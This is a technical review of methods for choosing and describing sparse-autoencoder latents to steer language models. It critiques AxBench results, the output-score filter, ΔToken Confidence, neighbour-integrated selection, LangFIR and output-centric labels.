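Neither answer meets the benchmark's requirements, yet the latent scores higher than every method in the original comparison, including prompting. Averaging before taking the harmonic mean can never give a lower score than averaging afterward, because the harmonic mean is concave. Such mixed results are also common in steering, since a strength that barely affects one prompt can be too strong for another.

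The judge could also affect the results. Jørgensen and Hansen show cases where AxBench's judge was clearly too harsh. With an "ornithology" latent clamped, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney in which he is a mousey-looking bird who grows up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, but a more capable judge might well have given it at least 1.

None of this would invalidate the comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents if the setup affected both groups alike, but the way the steering factor is chosen probably affects them differently. A latent whose lens tokens never appear may again get a very weak factor. The model then follows the instruction but ignores the concept, and scores 0. The filter removes mostly latents of this kind, so the choice of factor may have partly reintroduced the circularity of the open-ended test, even though the judge is independent.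 Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the factor on one set of generated texts from Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.105 when they used lens tokens and 0.140 when they used the judge's ratings.

### Comparison with supervised methods

In their published abstract, Arad and colleagues describe filtered SAEs as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". In another version of the paper, they write only "competitive with". In the body, they claim that filtered SAEs are the best representation-based method at layer 31 and reach 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20.

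The figure for layer 20 is wrong according to the paper's own table. The filtered SAE's score of 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602, but LoRA is not the best method in the table, and it changes the weights rather than the representations. ReFT-r1, which the paper treats as the main representation-based rival, scored 0.630, so the correct figure is 86.7%. The claim about layer 31 holds only if we exclude LoReFT, which also edits representations and scored 0.764, compared with 0.470 for the filtered SAE. Filtered SAEs reach about half of prompting's score at layer 20 and 44% at layer 31.

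More importantly, the scores for the supervised methods all come from Wu and colleagues. Arad and colleagues did not rerun these methods, so their SAE scores and the baseline scores come from different judges and different ways of averaging. A rough correction is to multiply Wu and colleagues' SAE scores by the filter's effect, assuming it would be equally large under their judge and averaging method. That gives 0.36 at layer 20 and 0.17 at layer 31. Filtered SAEs would then be about level with DiffMean and well behind ReFT-r1 and LoRA. Matching DiffMean is still a real improvement for a method that had ranked last, but it is a much smaller claim than the uncorrected comparison suggests.

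### How many concepts survive the filter

A filter also changes which concepts are in the average. The published baselines cover all 500 concepts per layer, while the filtered SAE scores cover only those whose latent passed. Arad and colleagues don't report how many did, but their averages set an upper limit. If the filtered scores are a subset of the unfiltered ones, and the surviving fraction $q$ has an average of 0.546, then these concepts alone contribute $0.546q$ to the overall average of 0.293. No score can be negative, so

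$$q \le \frac{0.293}{0.546} = 0.54$$

At most 268 of the 500 concepts can have remained after filtering at layer 20, and at most 411 at layer 31. The real number at layer 20 is probably far lower, because that layer is about halfway through Gemma-2-9B, where most output scores are close to zero.

The averages suggest that few latents scored 0.1 or more at layer 20. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338, and raising it again to 0.1 increased the average to 0.546. Latents with output scores between 0.001 and 0.01 must therefore have steered better than those between 0.01 and 0.1. There is no obvious reason for this, so it looks like noise from small groups. Arad and colleagues give no error bars. The steady rise at layer 31 is much smaller than the jump at layer 20, but more believable.

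The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method. A latent with a high output score strongly promotes one particular token, which suggests a concrete concept like "hair" more than an abstract one like "conditional statements in legal text". Prompting a model to mention hair is also easy. Jørgensen and Hansen found some direct evidence of this when they ran AxBench with simple topic labels instead of Neuronpedia labels, and scores rose for both prompting and SAEs. Comparing filtered SAEs with LoRA would require scoring LoRA on the surviving concepts alone.

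### Replications and replies

Liu and colleagues ran the filter on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with the official AxBench code and judge, and found no benefit. Many latents with high output scores produced text that was not fluent or did not follow the instruction, so the filter kept latents that the judge rated poorly. A score based on a single, strongly steered token could plausibly fail in this way. Liu and colleagues note that their experiment differs from the 9B one in model size, judge, instructions and choice of factor, and conclude that their result doesn't disprove the positive result for the 9B model.

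That is fair, but the disagreement is smaller than the layer numbers make it look. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B. The nearest equivalent in Gemma-2-9B is layer 31, where the filter gave an improvement of only 1.2 times. An effect of that size could easily disappear with a different judge. Filtering also roughly doubled generation success on Gemma-2-2B when success was measured by lens tokens, but did nothing when it was measured by the judge. The two tests differ in other ways, including the layers they cover, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the first result came from measuring the same thing twice.

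Jørgensen and Hansen offer a different remedy, replacing the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they counted the tokens in a post on which it was active, and used the count to predict whether the post had a given tag. They then discarded rare tags and any latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches between latent and tag in each forum. On instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering with these pairs scored about as well as the published LoRA result for several forums, at both layer 17 and layer 32.

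They then removed the output-score filter, which had a threshold of 0.001, and the results became only slightly worse. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' table, where the same threshold gave improvements of 1.27 and 1.07 times. We can't infer from this result what a threshold of 0.1 would have added.

More surprisingly, Jørgensen and Hansen also got good steering without the filter, using latents selected by activations. Arad and colleagues conclude that activations have little predictive power for finding latents that steer. The labels explain only part of this difference. Even without the filter, the selected latents still steered better than random ones when both had their Neuronpedia labels. A latent that tracks the topic of a whole post may be better for steering than one that is active on a single word. The steering worked at layer 17 without any tuning on that layer, which is in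 the first half of the model, where output scores are mostly near zero. Steering there evidently doesn't require a high output score.

Like Arad and colleagues, they took the LoRA score from the original paper and kept only their own best pairs, so their comparison with LoRA has the same weakness. They did run prompting on their own labels, and it still did better overall. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the remaining difference comes largely from lower fluency and weaker instruction following. They call steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model.

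Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the AxBench paper, answered them in June 2026 with a rap song. In his annotations to the lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone*, he repeats the paper's main argument that SAEs aren't competitive for this kind of steering and that no method working on a model's internals beats prompting at the basic task. He doesn't discuss the output-score filter, and the filtered results don't contradict his claim about prompting.

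Evidence from model families other than Gemma-2 is limited. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma-2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, which they list as a limitation. Jørgensen and Hansen tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama Scope and could not steer it well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested output-score selection on three models and five types of SAE, but as a comparison for its own measure, which did better on all three models.

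### When no latent for the concept scores well

AxBench takes its concepts from the latents, so every concept has a matching latent. A user instead starts with a concept, such as "formal tone" or "Hungarian history", and looks for a latent. If the only candidate has an output score of 0.0002, the filter rejects it and the user has no latent to steer with. Filtering raises the average for SAEs because it excludes cases like this from the benchmark.

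Filtering can't raise the total score over all 500 concepts, because no concept can score below zero. It may even discard latents that work. For instance, if 20% of the concepts at layer 20 passed the threshold of 0.1, the other 80% would still have a low average score of 0.23. Some of those latents presumably steer quite well using words that aren't in their lens lists.

The output score does save time, because it takes only seconds to compute, while a full test at a dozen or more strengths requires a lot of generated text and a judge to rate it. This makes the score useful for ranking candidate latents. A user can find more candidates by searching for the wanted word among lens tokens as well as labels, since a search of labels alone might miss some, such as the "hair" latent. If every candidate scores badly, it makes sense to run the full test on a few before giving up, particularly in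 early and middle layers, where the lens is least accurate.

The remaining alternatives are mostly outside the SAE. Prompting needs no examples and had the highest score at both layers. If prompting isn't an option, a user with labeled examples can compute a DiffMean direction or train ReFT-r1 for the concept they want. They could also use the examples to search for a better latent, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, but this gives up the main advantage of SAEs, that they need no labeled data. Potts points out that if a concept doesn't appear among an SAE's latents, the only remedy within the method is to change the setup and train another SAE. He estimates the training compute for Gemma Scope at $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that training thousands of small supervised models would often be cheaper. This cost matters mainly to users whose concept isn't in a public SAE.

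## Which other measures predict that a latent will steer?

The output score can reject latents that steer well with words outside their lens lists, so several groups have tried measures that don't depend on the list. The easiest to try is how well a latent's label predicts its activations, which many labelling pipelines already compute. Latents with accurate labels could plausibly steer better.

### Ninety SAEs and their labels

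In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Xu Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs that they trained themselves. They used three models, five architectures (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, which differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active) and six sparsity levels, from about 50 active latents per token to about 820. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and reads the residual stream at one layer: layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 17 of Qwen-2.5-3B or layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. (The Gemma-2-2B latents that they list as examples carry the layer number 20, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.)

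They measured the interpretability of a latent in three steps:

1. A language model reads 15 short passages that activate the latent and writes a label.
2. It then receives the label and 14 new passages, of which four activate the latent and ten are random.
3. It picks the passages that it expects to activate the latent. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

A model that picked no passages would get the ten random ones right and score 0.71, provided none of them activated the latent. A score of 0.7 is therefore poor.

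The interpretability of an SAE is the average over 100 random latents. Its steering score is the average AxBench score of the same latents, each steered toward its own label. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau_b$, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

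Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, Kendall's $\tau_b$ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this weak relationship probably comes from sparsity. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average $\tau_b$ was only 0.165, with an interval that includes zero. The relationship was clear at about 50 active latents per token (0.543) but absent or slightly negative at 520 and 820. SAEs that reconstructed activations better also scored lower on both interpretability and steering, which would be expected if having more active latents helps reconstruction but harms the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between interpretability and steering to training for reconstruction, which they say makes latents interpretable but not useful.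 Their own correlation between reconstruction and interpretability is negative (−0.405 for explained variance), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training for reconstruction makes latents interpretable.

These results compare whole SAEs, but a user typically has one SAE and has to choose a latent. The more relevant experiment for that choice used only the most interpretable tenth of the latents in each SAE for steering. Compared with using all the latents, the steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

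Vague labels may explain part of this. One of the paper's examples of a latent that steers well despite low interpretability is latent 589 in a Gemma-2-2B SAE, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Its interpretability score is 0.57 and its steering score is 1.32, higher than the average for prompting in the original AxBench comparison. With the latent clamped, the model wrote that The Body Shop was planning to open in Central World. This fits the label, but so would almost any English sentence. Activations are harder to predict from a vague label than from a precise one, but the concept is easier to find in the output. The latent labeled "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions" scored 1.00 for interpretability and 0 for steering. Judging unsteered text against the same labels would show how much of each steering score comes from the label rather than from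 steering.

### ΔToken Confidence

Since interpretability did not pick out good latents, Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure, ΔToken Confidence. Like the output score, it compares the next-token distribution after a neutral prompt ("From my experience,") with and without clamping. Unlike the output score, it uses only the sizes of the probabilities and not the tokens they belong to. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(k)}$, they define

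$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}$$

$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{clamped} - C_k^{normal}$$

and look for latents with a large $|\Delta C_k|$. (Their appendix describes the intervention as multiplying the latent's activation by 10. Taken literally, this would do nothing to a latent that is inactive on the prompt, as most are, so their code presumably sets or raises the activation instead.)

They describe a negative $\Delta C_k$ as a sign that clamping made the distribution sharper. That is wrong for most values of $k$, as three distributions with $k = 10$ show. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, $C_{10}$ is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and nine have 0.001, it is

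$$C_{10} = -\frac{\log 0.99 + 9 \log 0.001}{10} \approx \frac{0.01 + 62.17}{10} \approx 6.2$$

If all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2's vocabulary are equally likely, $C_{10}$ is about 12.5. So $C_{10}$ rises when the model shifts from splitting its probability among ten tokens to putting nearly all of it on one, and also when it shifts from those ten tokens to spreading its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The first rise happens because the average gives the nine negligible tokens as much weight as the dominant one.

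With $k = 1$ this problem disappears, and that is the value behind the main results. The measure then reduces to

$$\Delta C_1 = \log \frac{p_{normal}}{p_{clamped}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of whichever token is most likely in that run. Suppose that the top token normally has a probability of 0.2. A latent that makes the model write "hair" with a probability of 0.8 gets −1.39, and one that flattens the distribution until the top token has 0.02 gets 2.30. A latent that replaces the usual top token with "hair" at the same probability of 0.2 gets exactly zero. A user might well want that latent, since it promotes a word without making the model repeat it, but the measure puts it last.

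ΔToken Confidence also doesn't measure which concept a latent promotes. It can find latents that have some effect, but the user then has to find out what the effect is. The "primary" latent, for instance, might get an excellent score for promoting "school". The output score at least depends on whether the promoted word is one that the decoder direction points to.

### How much better is it?

These are the average steering scores, taken over the 30 SAEs for each model:

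| Model | All latents | Selected by output score | Selected by ΔToken Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The gains in the last column average about 30%, but the abstract claims an improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The higher figure seems to come from subtracting percentages that have a different base. For each model, the paper reports how much each method improved on using all latents:

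| Model | ΔToken Confidence | Output score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 146.28% | 74.87% | 71.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 132.89% | 70.43% | 62.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 103.73% | 80.03% | 23.70 |

The differences average exactly 52.52 percentage points, expressed as a percentage of the score without selection. That score is much lower than the one obtained by selecting by output score, so this is not a 52.52% improvement over selecting by output score.

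The advantage of ΔToken Confidence is also less consistent than the paper suggests. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. For Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.389, against 0.143 for ΔToken Confidence. Over all 90 SAEs, ΔToken Confidence scored 0.079 higher on average, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.131. Wang and colleagues also chose $k = 1$ because it gave the best steering scores. With $k$ set to 3, 5 or 10, the scores averaged 0.274 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.338 on Qwen-2.5-3B, only 16% to 18% better than the output score.

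A more serious problem is how Wang and colleagues chose the latents. For each SAE, they ranked latents by $\Delta C_1$ and formed subsets from both ends of the ranking, such as the top one to five latents and the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. They then ran AxBench on the subsets and kept the best one for each SAE. AxBench uses separate instructions to choose a steering strength, but Wang and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the subset, so they seem to report the same scores they used to choose it.

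This can make a worthless ranking look good. Suppose that 15% of latents score 0.9 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.135, about the same as for Gemma-2-2B. Now rank the latents at random and keep the better of the first and the last. The chance that at least one of the two is a good latent is

$$1 - 0.85^2 \approx 0.28$$

so the winner's average score is about 0.25, nearly twice the average for all latents. Adding larger subsets to the competition can only raise the winner's score further. Real scores are less extreme than these, which would make the effect smaller, but with this method the rise from 0.133 to 0.328 is not good evidence that the measure works.

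The comparison with the output score has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same subset size, but they seem to have searched for the best subset only for their own. If so, the table's results for the output score are more trustworthy than those for their method. Selecting latents by output score raised the average by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 on all three models, at middle layers where few latents have high output scores. This supports the output score, whereas the earlier replication on Gemma-2-2B found no benefit.

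### Interpretability after selection

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* claims that interpretability stops mattering among the latents that steer well. The October 2025 version correlates each SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain from selection and finds a $\tau_b$ of −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. The ICLR 2026 version instead uses the steering score after selection and finds 0.082, again with an interval that includes zero.

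Neither number shows that, among latents that steer, the more interpretable ones are no better. Both use the SAE's average interpretability over its 100 random latents, most of which the selection has removed. The score after selection may also depend on only a few latents, which would make it noisier and weaken the correlation. For the percentage gain, an SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large increase. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so this would lower the correlation even if selection had nothing to do with interpretability. A proper test would compare the interpretability of the selected latents with their own steering scores.

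### Selecting latents from examples

A user who can supply examples of the wanted behaviour doesn't need labels. The user usually runs the model and the SAE on good and bad examples, computes a statistic for each latent, and keeps the top $k$. The steering vector is the sum of the selected latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by the latent's average activation and negated if the latent is more active on the bad examples. Typically $k$ is in the hundreds, so the aim is no longer to find a single latent that steers.

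Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined four such statistics:

- Diffmean is the difference in a latent's average activation between good and bad examples.
- SAIF is the difference in how often the latent is active.
- STA requires a large difference in both.
- SpARE is the mutual information between the latent's activation and the behaviour, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

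They tested these at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: answering from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, and continuing provocative prompts without toxicity. As $k$ grew from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. It should have kept rising if a higher rank meant a more useful latent and every selected latent helped. Latents further down the ranking therefore seem to add little, and some do harm.

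A second test is less convincing. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. But about half of the latents drawn would come from the original set, and if all the latents in that range were equally good, about half of the sets would beat the original by chance. The test therefore shows only that the top 100 is not the best possible set of 100.

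They attribute these results to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents. One of these latents may have a high statistic while others are active on fewer of the examples and rank lower, even though their decoder directions push the model in much the same way. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers to separate the two kinds of example and found that some low-ranked latents point in nearly the same direction as the classifier. But they did not measure the steering effect of these latents individually, and Drechsel and Herbold's results show that a direction that separates two kinds of text well may barely steer.

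Neighbour-integrated selection uses similarity between decoder directions to recover the split latents:

1. Rank the latents by one of the statistics and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked latent in the pool as a core latent, and add the $\beta$ latents in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to its own.
3. Continue down the ranking until there are $k$ latents in total.
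4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity with any core latent.

For example, with $k = 100$ and $\beta = 4$, there would be 20 core latents and 80 neighbours if no neighbours overlapped. A neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.2 would get a fifth of its usual weight. The pool stops at rank 200, so the method cannot recover latents ranked lower.

The table shows how much the method raised the success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four statistics. The third model, Gemma-3-12B, was included to check the method on a larger model.

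| Model | Using the passage | Positive tone | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Success rose in 35 of the 36 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for Diffmean on toxicity with Llama-2-7B. Liu, Wang and Zou note that this combination had abnormally high success at some values of $k$ because the model had stopped producing meaningful text, and meaningless text is rarely toxic. They chose a low $k$ for the main comparison to limit this.

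The most useful control is on Gemma-2-2B, again for toxicity. When they replaced the neighbours with random latents from the pool, success fell below that of the plain top $k$ for all four statistics, whereas with the real neighbours it rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Choosing similar latents therefore matters. (The baselines in this control are lower than those in the main comparison, for instance 68.6% against 73.8% for Diffmean, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

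It is less clear that the neighbours are pieces of one split concept. One of the top five Diffmean latents for toxicity is labeled "expressions of strong frustration or anger". Its neighbours have labels about profanity and negative emotions, as the explanation predicts. Their cosine similarities are about 0.2, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But another of the five is labeled as discussions of values in relationships, and its nearest neighbours have labels about women's health at work (0.54) and programming errors (0.44). These neighbours look unrelated, yet their similarities are higher, so the weighting gives them more influence. Either similar decoder directions don't reliably mean similar concepts, or the labels describe these latents badly.

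On most of these tasks, the selected latents steered better than contrastive activation addition, which uses the same examples without an SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the best success rates with SAE latents were 50.5% for positive tone and 75.5% for toxicity, compared with 42.5% and 70.8% for contrastive activation addition. The exception was the task of using the passage, where contrastive activation addition did slightly better, at 60.3%. SAEs did better here than on AxBench, but these results come from large groups of latents chosen with labeled data.

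### Finding latents for a language

Sometimes a user has examples of what they want and no natural set of bad examples. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, handle one such case, making a model write in a given language, by using random tokens as the contrast. They start with sentences in the target language, usually 100. For each sentence, they generate a sequence of similar length by drawing tokens at random from the vocabulary. They then run the model and SAE on both and compute the share of sequences in which each latent $j$ is active on at least one token:

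$$\rho_j = \frac{\text{sequences in which latent } j \text{ is active}}{\text{all sequences}}$$

A latent qualifies if $\rho_j$ is at least $\tau$ for the real sentences and below $\tau$ for the random sequences. By default, $\tau$ is 1, so a qualifying latent is active in every real sentence and inactive in at least one random sequence.

The first condition alone is almost useless, because many latents are active in nearly any text, including some that respond to punctuation or spaces. About nine tenths of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the random-token filter removed nearly all the candidates and left fewer than five latents per language. For every language except English, the strongest remaining latent was active almost only on that language. When the researchers steered without the filter, accuracy fell by a factor of about 18, even after they retuned the other settings.

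They also tested whether the surviving latents affect the model's predictions by removing the directions of the top two from the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measuring how well the model predicted text in several languages. Prediction got much worse in the target language and hardly changed in the others, with larger effects in later layers. English was again the exception, since removing its latents did almost nothing. The researchers suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models and spread over many latents.

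For steering, they added the selected decoder directions to the residual stream, weighted by average activation. The model had to translate English sentences under a prompt that didn't name the target language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. These are the averages over 12 languages and three datasets:

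| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| DiffMean, with parallel translations | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR does slightly better than DiffMean, which needs sentences in several languages, and much worse than the prompt. In a second task, the model had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language. LangFIR beat the prompt on all three models, mainly because the models, when prompted, usually ignored the instruction and answered in English. It also beat DiffMean on two of the three.

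On Llama-3.1-8B, a single latent was enough for most of the effect, and ten sentences worked about as well as 100. This is a much better result for choosing latents by activation than most of the evidence so far. The reason may be that language is an unusual concept. In a Portuguese text, nearly every word comes just before another Portuguese word, so a latent that detects Portuguese is also active where the model is about to write it. That removes the difference between selecting latents at the concept word and just before it, which mattered in Drechsel and Herbold's experiments. (Their own methods barely steered language, perhaps because a push strong enough to turn English into Portuguese would have broken their limit on damage to general language modelling.)

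Wong and colleagues suggest using the same kind of contrast for other concepts, but random tokens would not work for many of them. With sentences about hair, for example, the filter would remove latents for punctuation but keep those for ordinary English grammar, because random tokens lack grammar too. The contrast would have to be normal text about other things, so the method would again need a second set of examples.

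### Selecting latents with gradients

Statistics on activations show which latents go with a behaviour. A gradient estimates what each latent would do to it. The user chooses a quantity $m$ that should rise, such as the log-probability of "hair" after some prompts, or of "she" minus that of "he". One run through the model and one backward pass give the gradient $g$ of $m$ with respect to the residual vector. Raising latent $i$ by a small amount $s$ then changes $m$ by approximately

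$$\Delta m \approx s\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

This is the first-order approximation from the discussion of the Jacobian, reduced to a single output. Multiplying $g$ by the decoder matrix gives the estimate for every latent at once. The number of runs therefore depends only on the number of prompts, whereas the output score needs a separate run for each latent.

Researchers often use a related quantity, the attribution $a_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, which also includes the latent's current activation. It estimates the latent's contribution to $m$ on this prompt, and so the effect of removing it. For steering, this can give the wrong ranking. Suppose latent A has an activation of 4 and $g \cdot d_A = 0.1$, while latent B is inactive and $g \cdot d_B = 0.5$. The attributions are 0.4 and 0, so A appears to matter more. But raising each latent by 2 would increase $m$ by 0.2 for A and by 1.0 for B. A user who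 wants to introduce a new concept is usually looking for latents like B, because a latent for that concept should be inactive on a neutral prompt.

Guo and colleagues' tests of first-order predictions and the success of Drechsel and Herbold's gradient directions suggest that choosing latents by gradient should work fairly well, at least at low strengths. But neither group tested whether clamping latents chosen this way produces good text about a concept, and the gradient contains no information about fluency.

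Unlike ΔToken Confidence, the gradient lets the user specify what the latent should promote. But some concepts, such as "formal tone", have no obvious target word. For formal tone, one could use the log-probability of formal sentences minus that of informal versions, which again requires examples. Because the gradient takes so little compute, it makes sense to use it to narrow the list to a few dozen latents, then clamp those and read what the model writes.

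| Measure | Data needed | Cost | What it measures | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | Texts that activate the latent | About 10 minutes per SAE | Whether the label predicts activations | AxBench: the top tenth steered worse than average on two of three models |
| Output score | A neutral prompt | One clamped run per latent | Rise in the probability of the best lens token | AxBench: 1.2 to 1.9 times the unfiltered score in two studies, no benefit in a third |
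| ΔToken Confidence | A neutral prompt | One clamped run per latent | Change in the probability of the top token, whatever it is | AxBench: 2.0 to 2.5 times the unfiltered score, probably inflated by the choice of subsets |
| Top $k$ by activation statistics | Good and bad examples | One run per example, for all latents | Difference in activation between the two | Success on three tasks, which levelled off or fell as $k$ grew |
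| Neighbour-integrated selection | The same examples | The same, plus comparing decoder directions | The same difference, plus similarity to high-ranked latents | The same tasks: typically 1 to 2 points better than the top $k$ |
| LangFIR | 10 to 100 sentences in one language | Two runs per sentence, for all latents | Activity in every sentence but not in every random sequence | Translation: slightly better than DiffMean, worse than prompting |
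| Gradient | Prompts and a target word or text | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all latents | Estimated effect of a small push on the target | Real pushes on four models: accurate only at low strengths |

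## How are latents described from their effects, and are those descriptions better?

The output score and its alternatives help a user choose which latent to clamp, but the labels the user reads still mostly come from activating texts. Another approach is to write labels from the latents' effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this, VocabProj and TokenChange, and compared them with MaxAct on 9,600 SAE latents and 2,560 neurons from small open models. They conclude that labels written from effects describe those effects better than MaxAct labels do, and that using both effects and activating texts works best. Their results support this fairly well for Gemma-2-2B but are more mixed for the other models.

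### From promoted tokens to a description

In the last step of every method, an explainer model, here GPT-4o mini, reads evidence about a latent and writes a short description. For MaxAct, Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly reused descriptions that Neuronpedia had already produced from texts that activate each latent.

VocabProj uses the logit lens:

1. Apply the lens to the latent's decoder direction.
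2. Take the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The lowest are the tokens that the latent should make less likely.
3. Ask the explainer what theme the tokens share, and tell it to ignore noise.

TokenChange clamps the latent and measures the effect:

1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text. Record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
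2. Run the model on the same passages with the latent clamped to a high value.
3. Average the change in each token's logit over all 1,024 positions.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens with the largest rises and the 20 with the largest falls.

With $z_n(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ at position $n$, the average in step 3 is

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{1}{1{,}024}\sum_{n=1}^{1{,}024}\big[z_n^{clamped}(v) - z_n^{normal}(v)\big]$$

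Because the whole model runs, this average includes whatever the later layers do with the decoder direction. For the "primary" latent at layer 8, VocabProj would return only forms of "primary", while TokenChange should also return "school" if clamping has a similar effect on random passages as it had after "She saw a".

However, a token's logit can change a lot with negligible effect on what the model writes. If a token has a probability of one in a billion and its logit rises by 5, its probability becomes roughly 150 in a billion. Such a token could top the TokenChange list without ever appearing in the text. This may be why some TokenChange descriptions contain stray material, as in the one that mentions weeks and weekends "along with some programming or markup elements".

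Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods in two ways. In a raw ensemble, the explainer sees the evidence from several methods at once and writes a single description. A concatenated ensemble simply puts the finished descriptions one after another. (They also asked a language model to summarise the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse.)

### Latents with a different input and output

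MaxAct and VocabProj give different descriptions of the "war" latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list activating passages about Amazon winning a game, a triumph on the financial side, a bidding war and the culture wars. MaxAct uses these passages to produce a description about bidding and offers in a competitive context. The lens tokens are spellings of "war", "guerra" and a Russian word for war, so the VocabProj description is "the concept of 'war'".

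The ensemble description includes both the latent's trigger (bidding and conflict) and its output (words about warfare). It then adds, less helpfully, that the latent focuses on "competitive strategies and conflicts". The explainer had enough evidence to identify phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but did not do so.

Their blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives another example, latent 5635 in an SAE for the feed-forward output of layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. It is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and it promotes "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The latent promotes words that often follow the word the model has just read, as in "election year" and "inauguration day", much as the "contact" latent promoted "lenses". Here, though, the follow-on words are at the top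 of the lens list, so VocabProj describes the effect correctly.

### Testing a description from both sides

The input test asks whether a description is good enough to write sentences that activate the latent:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not.
2. The model and the SAE run on all ten, and the latent's highest activation in each sentence counts as its value for that sentence.
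3. The description passes if the first five have a higher average than the other five.

This is lenient, because a description passes even if the latent is active on only one of the first five sentences and inactive on all nine others. An irrelevant description would pass about half the time for a neuron, which nearly always has some nonzero value. An SAE latent is usually inactive on all ten sentences, so both averages are zero and the description fails. Scores for neurons and SAE latents are therefore not comparable.

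The output test asks whether the description identifies the text that clamping produces:

1. The model continues three openings, such as "I think" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens each, with the latent clamped to one of four values. This gives 12 texts.
2. The model does the same with two random latents, giving two more sets of 12.
3. A judge model reads the description and the three sets, and picks the set that fits best. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

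The clamping values shift the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5, averaged over the openings. In a check on 800 latents from Gemma-2-2B, divergences of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results but worse text, including a long run of "purchase purchase purchase".

Two of the four clamping values are negative, which pushes the model away from the decoder direction. For a latent described as urgent global issues such as epidemics, the positive values produced text about contagion and crises, while the negative values produced remarks about films and software development. Half of each set of texts may therefore contain little evidence about what the latent promotes, which makes the test harder. A description could also pass the test by naming something the latent suppresses, since negative clamping could produce text about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not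 separate promotion from suppression.

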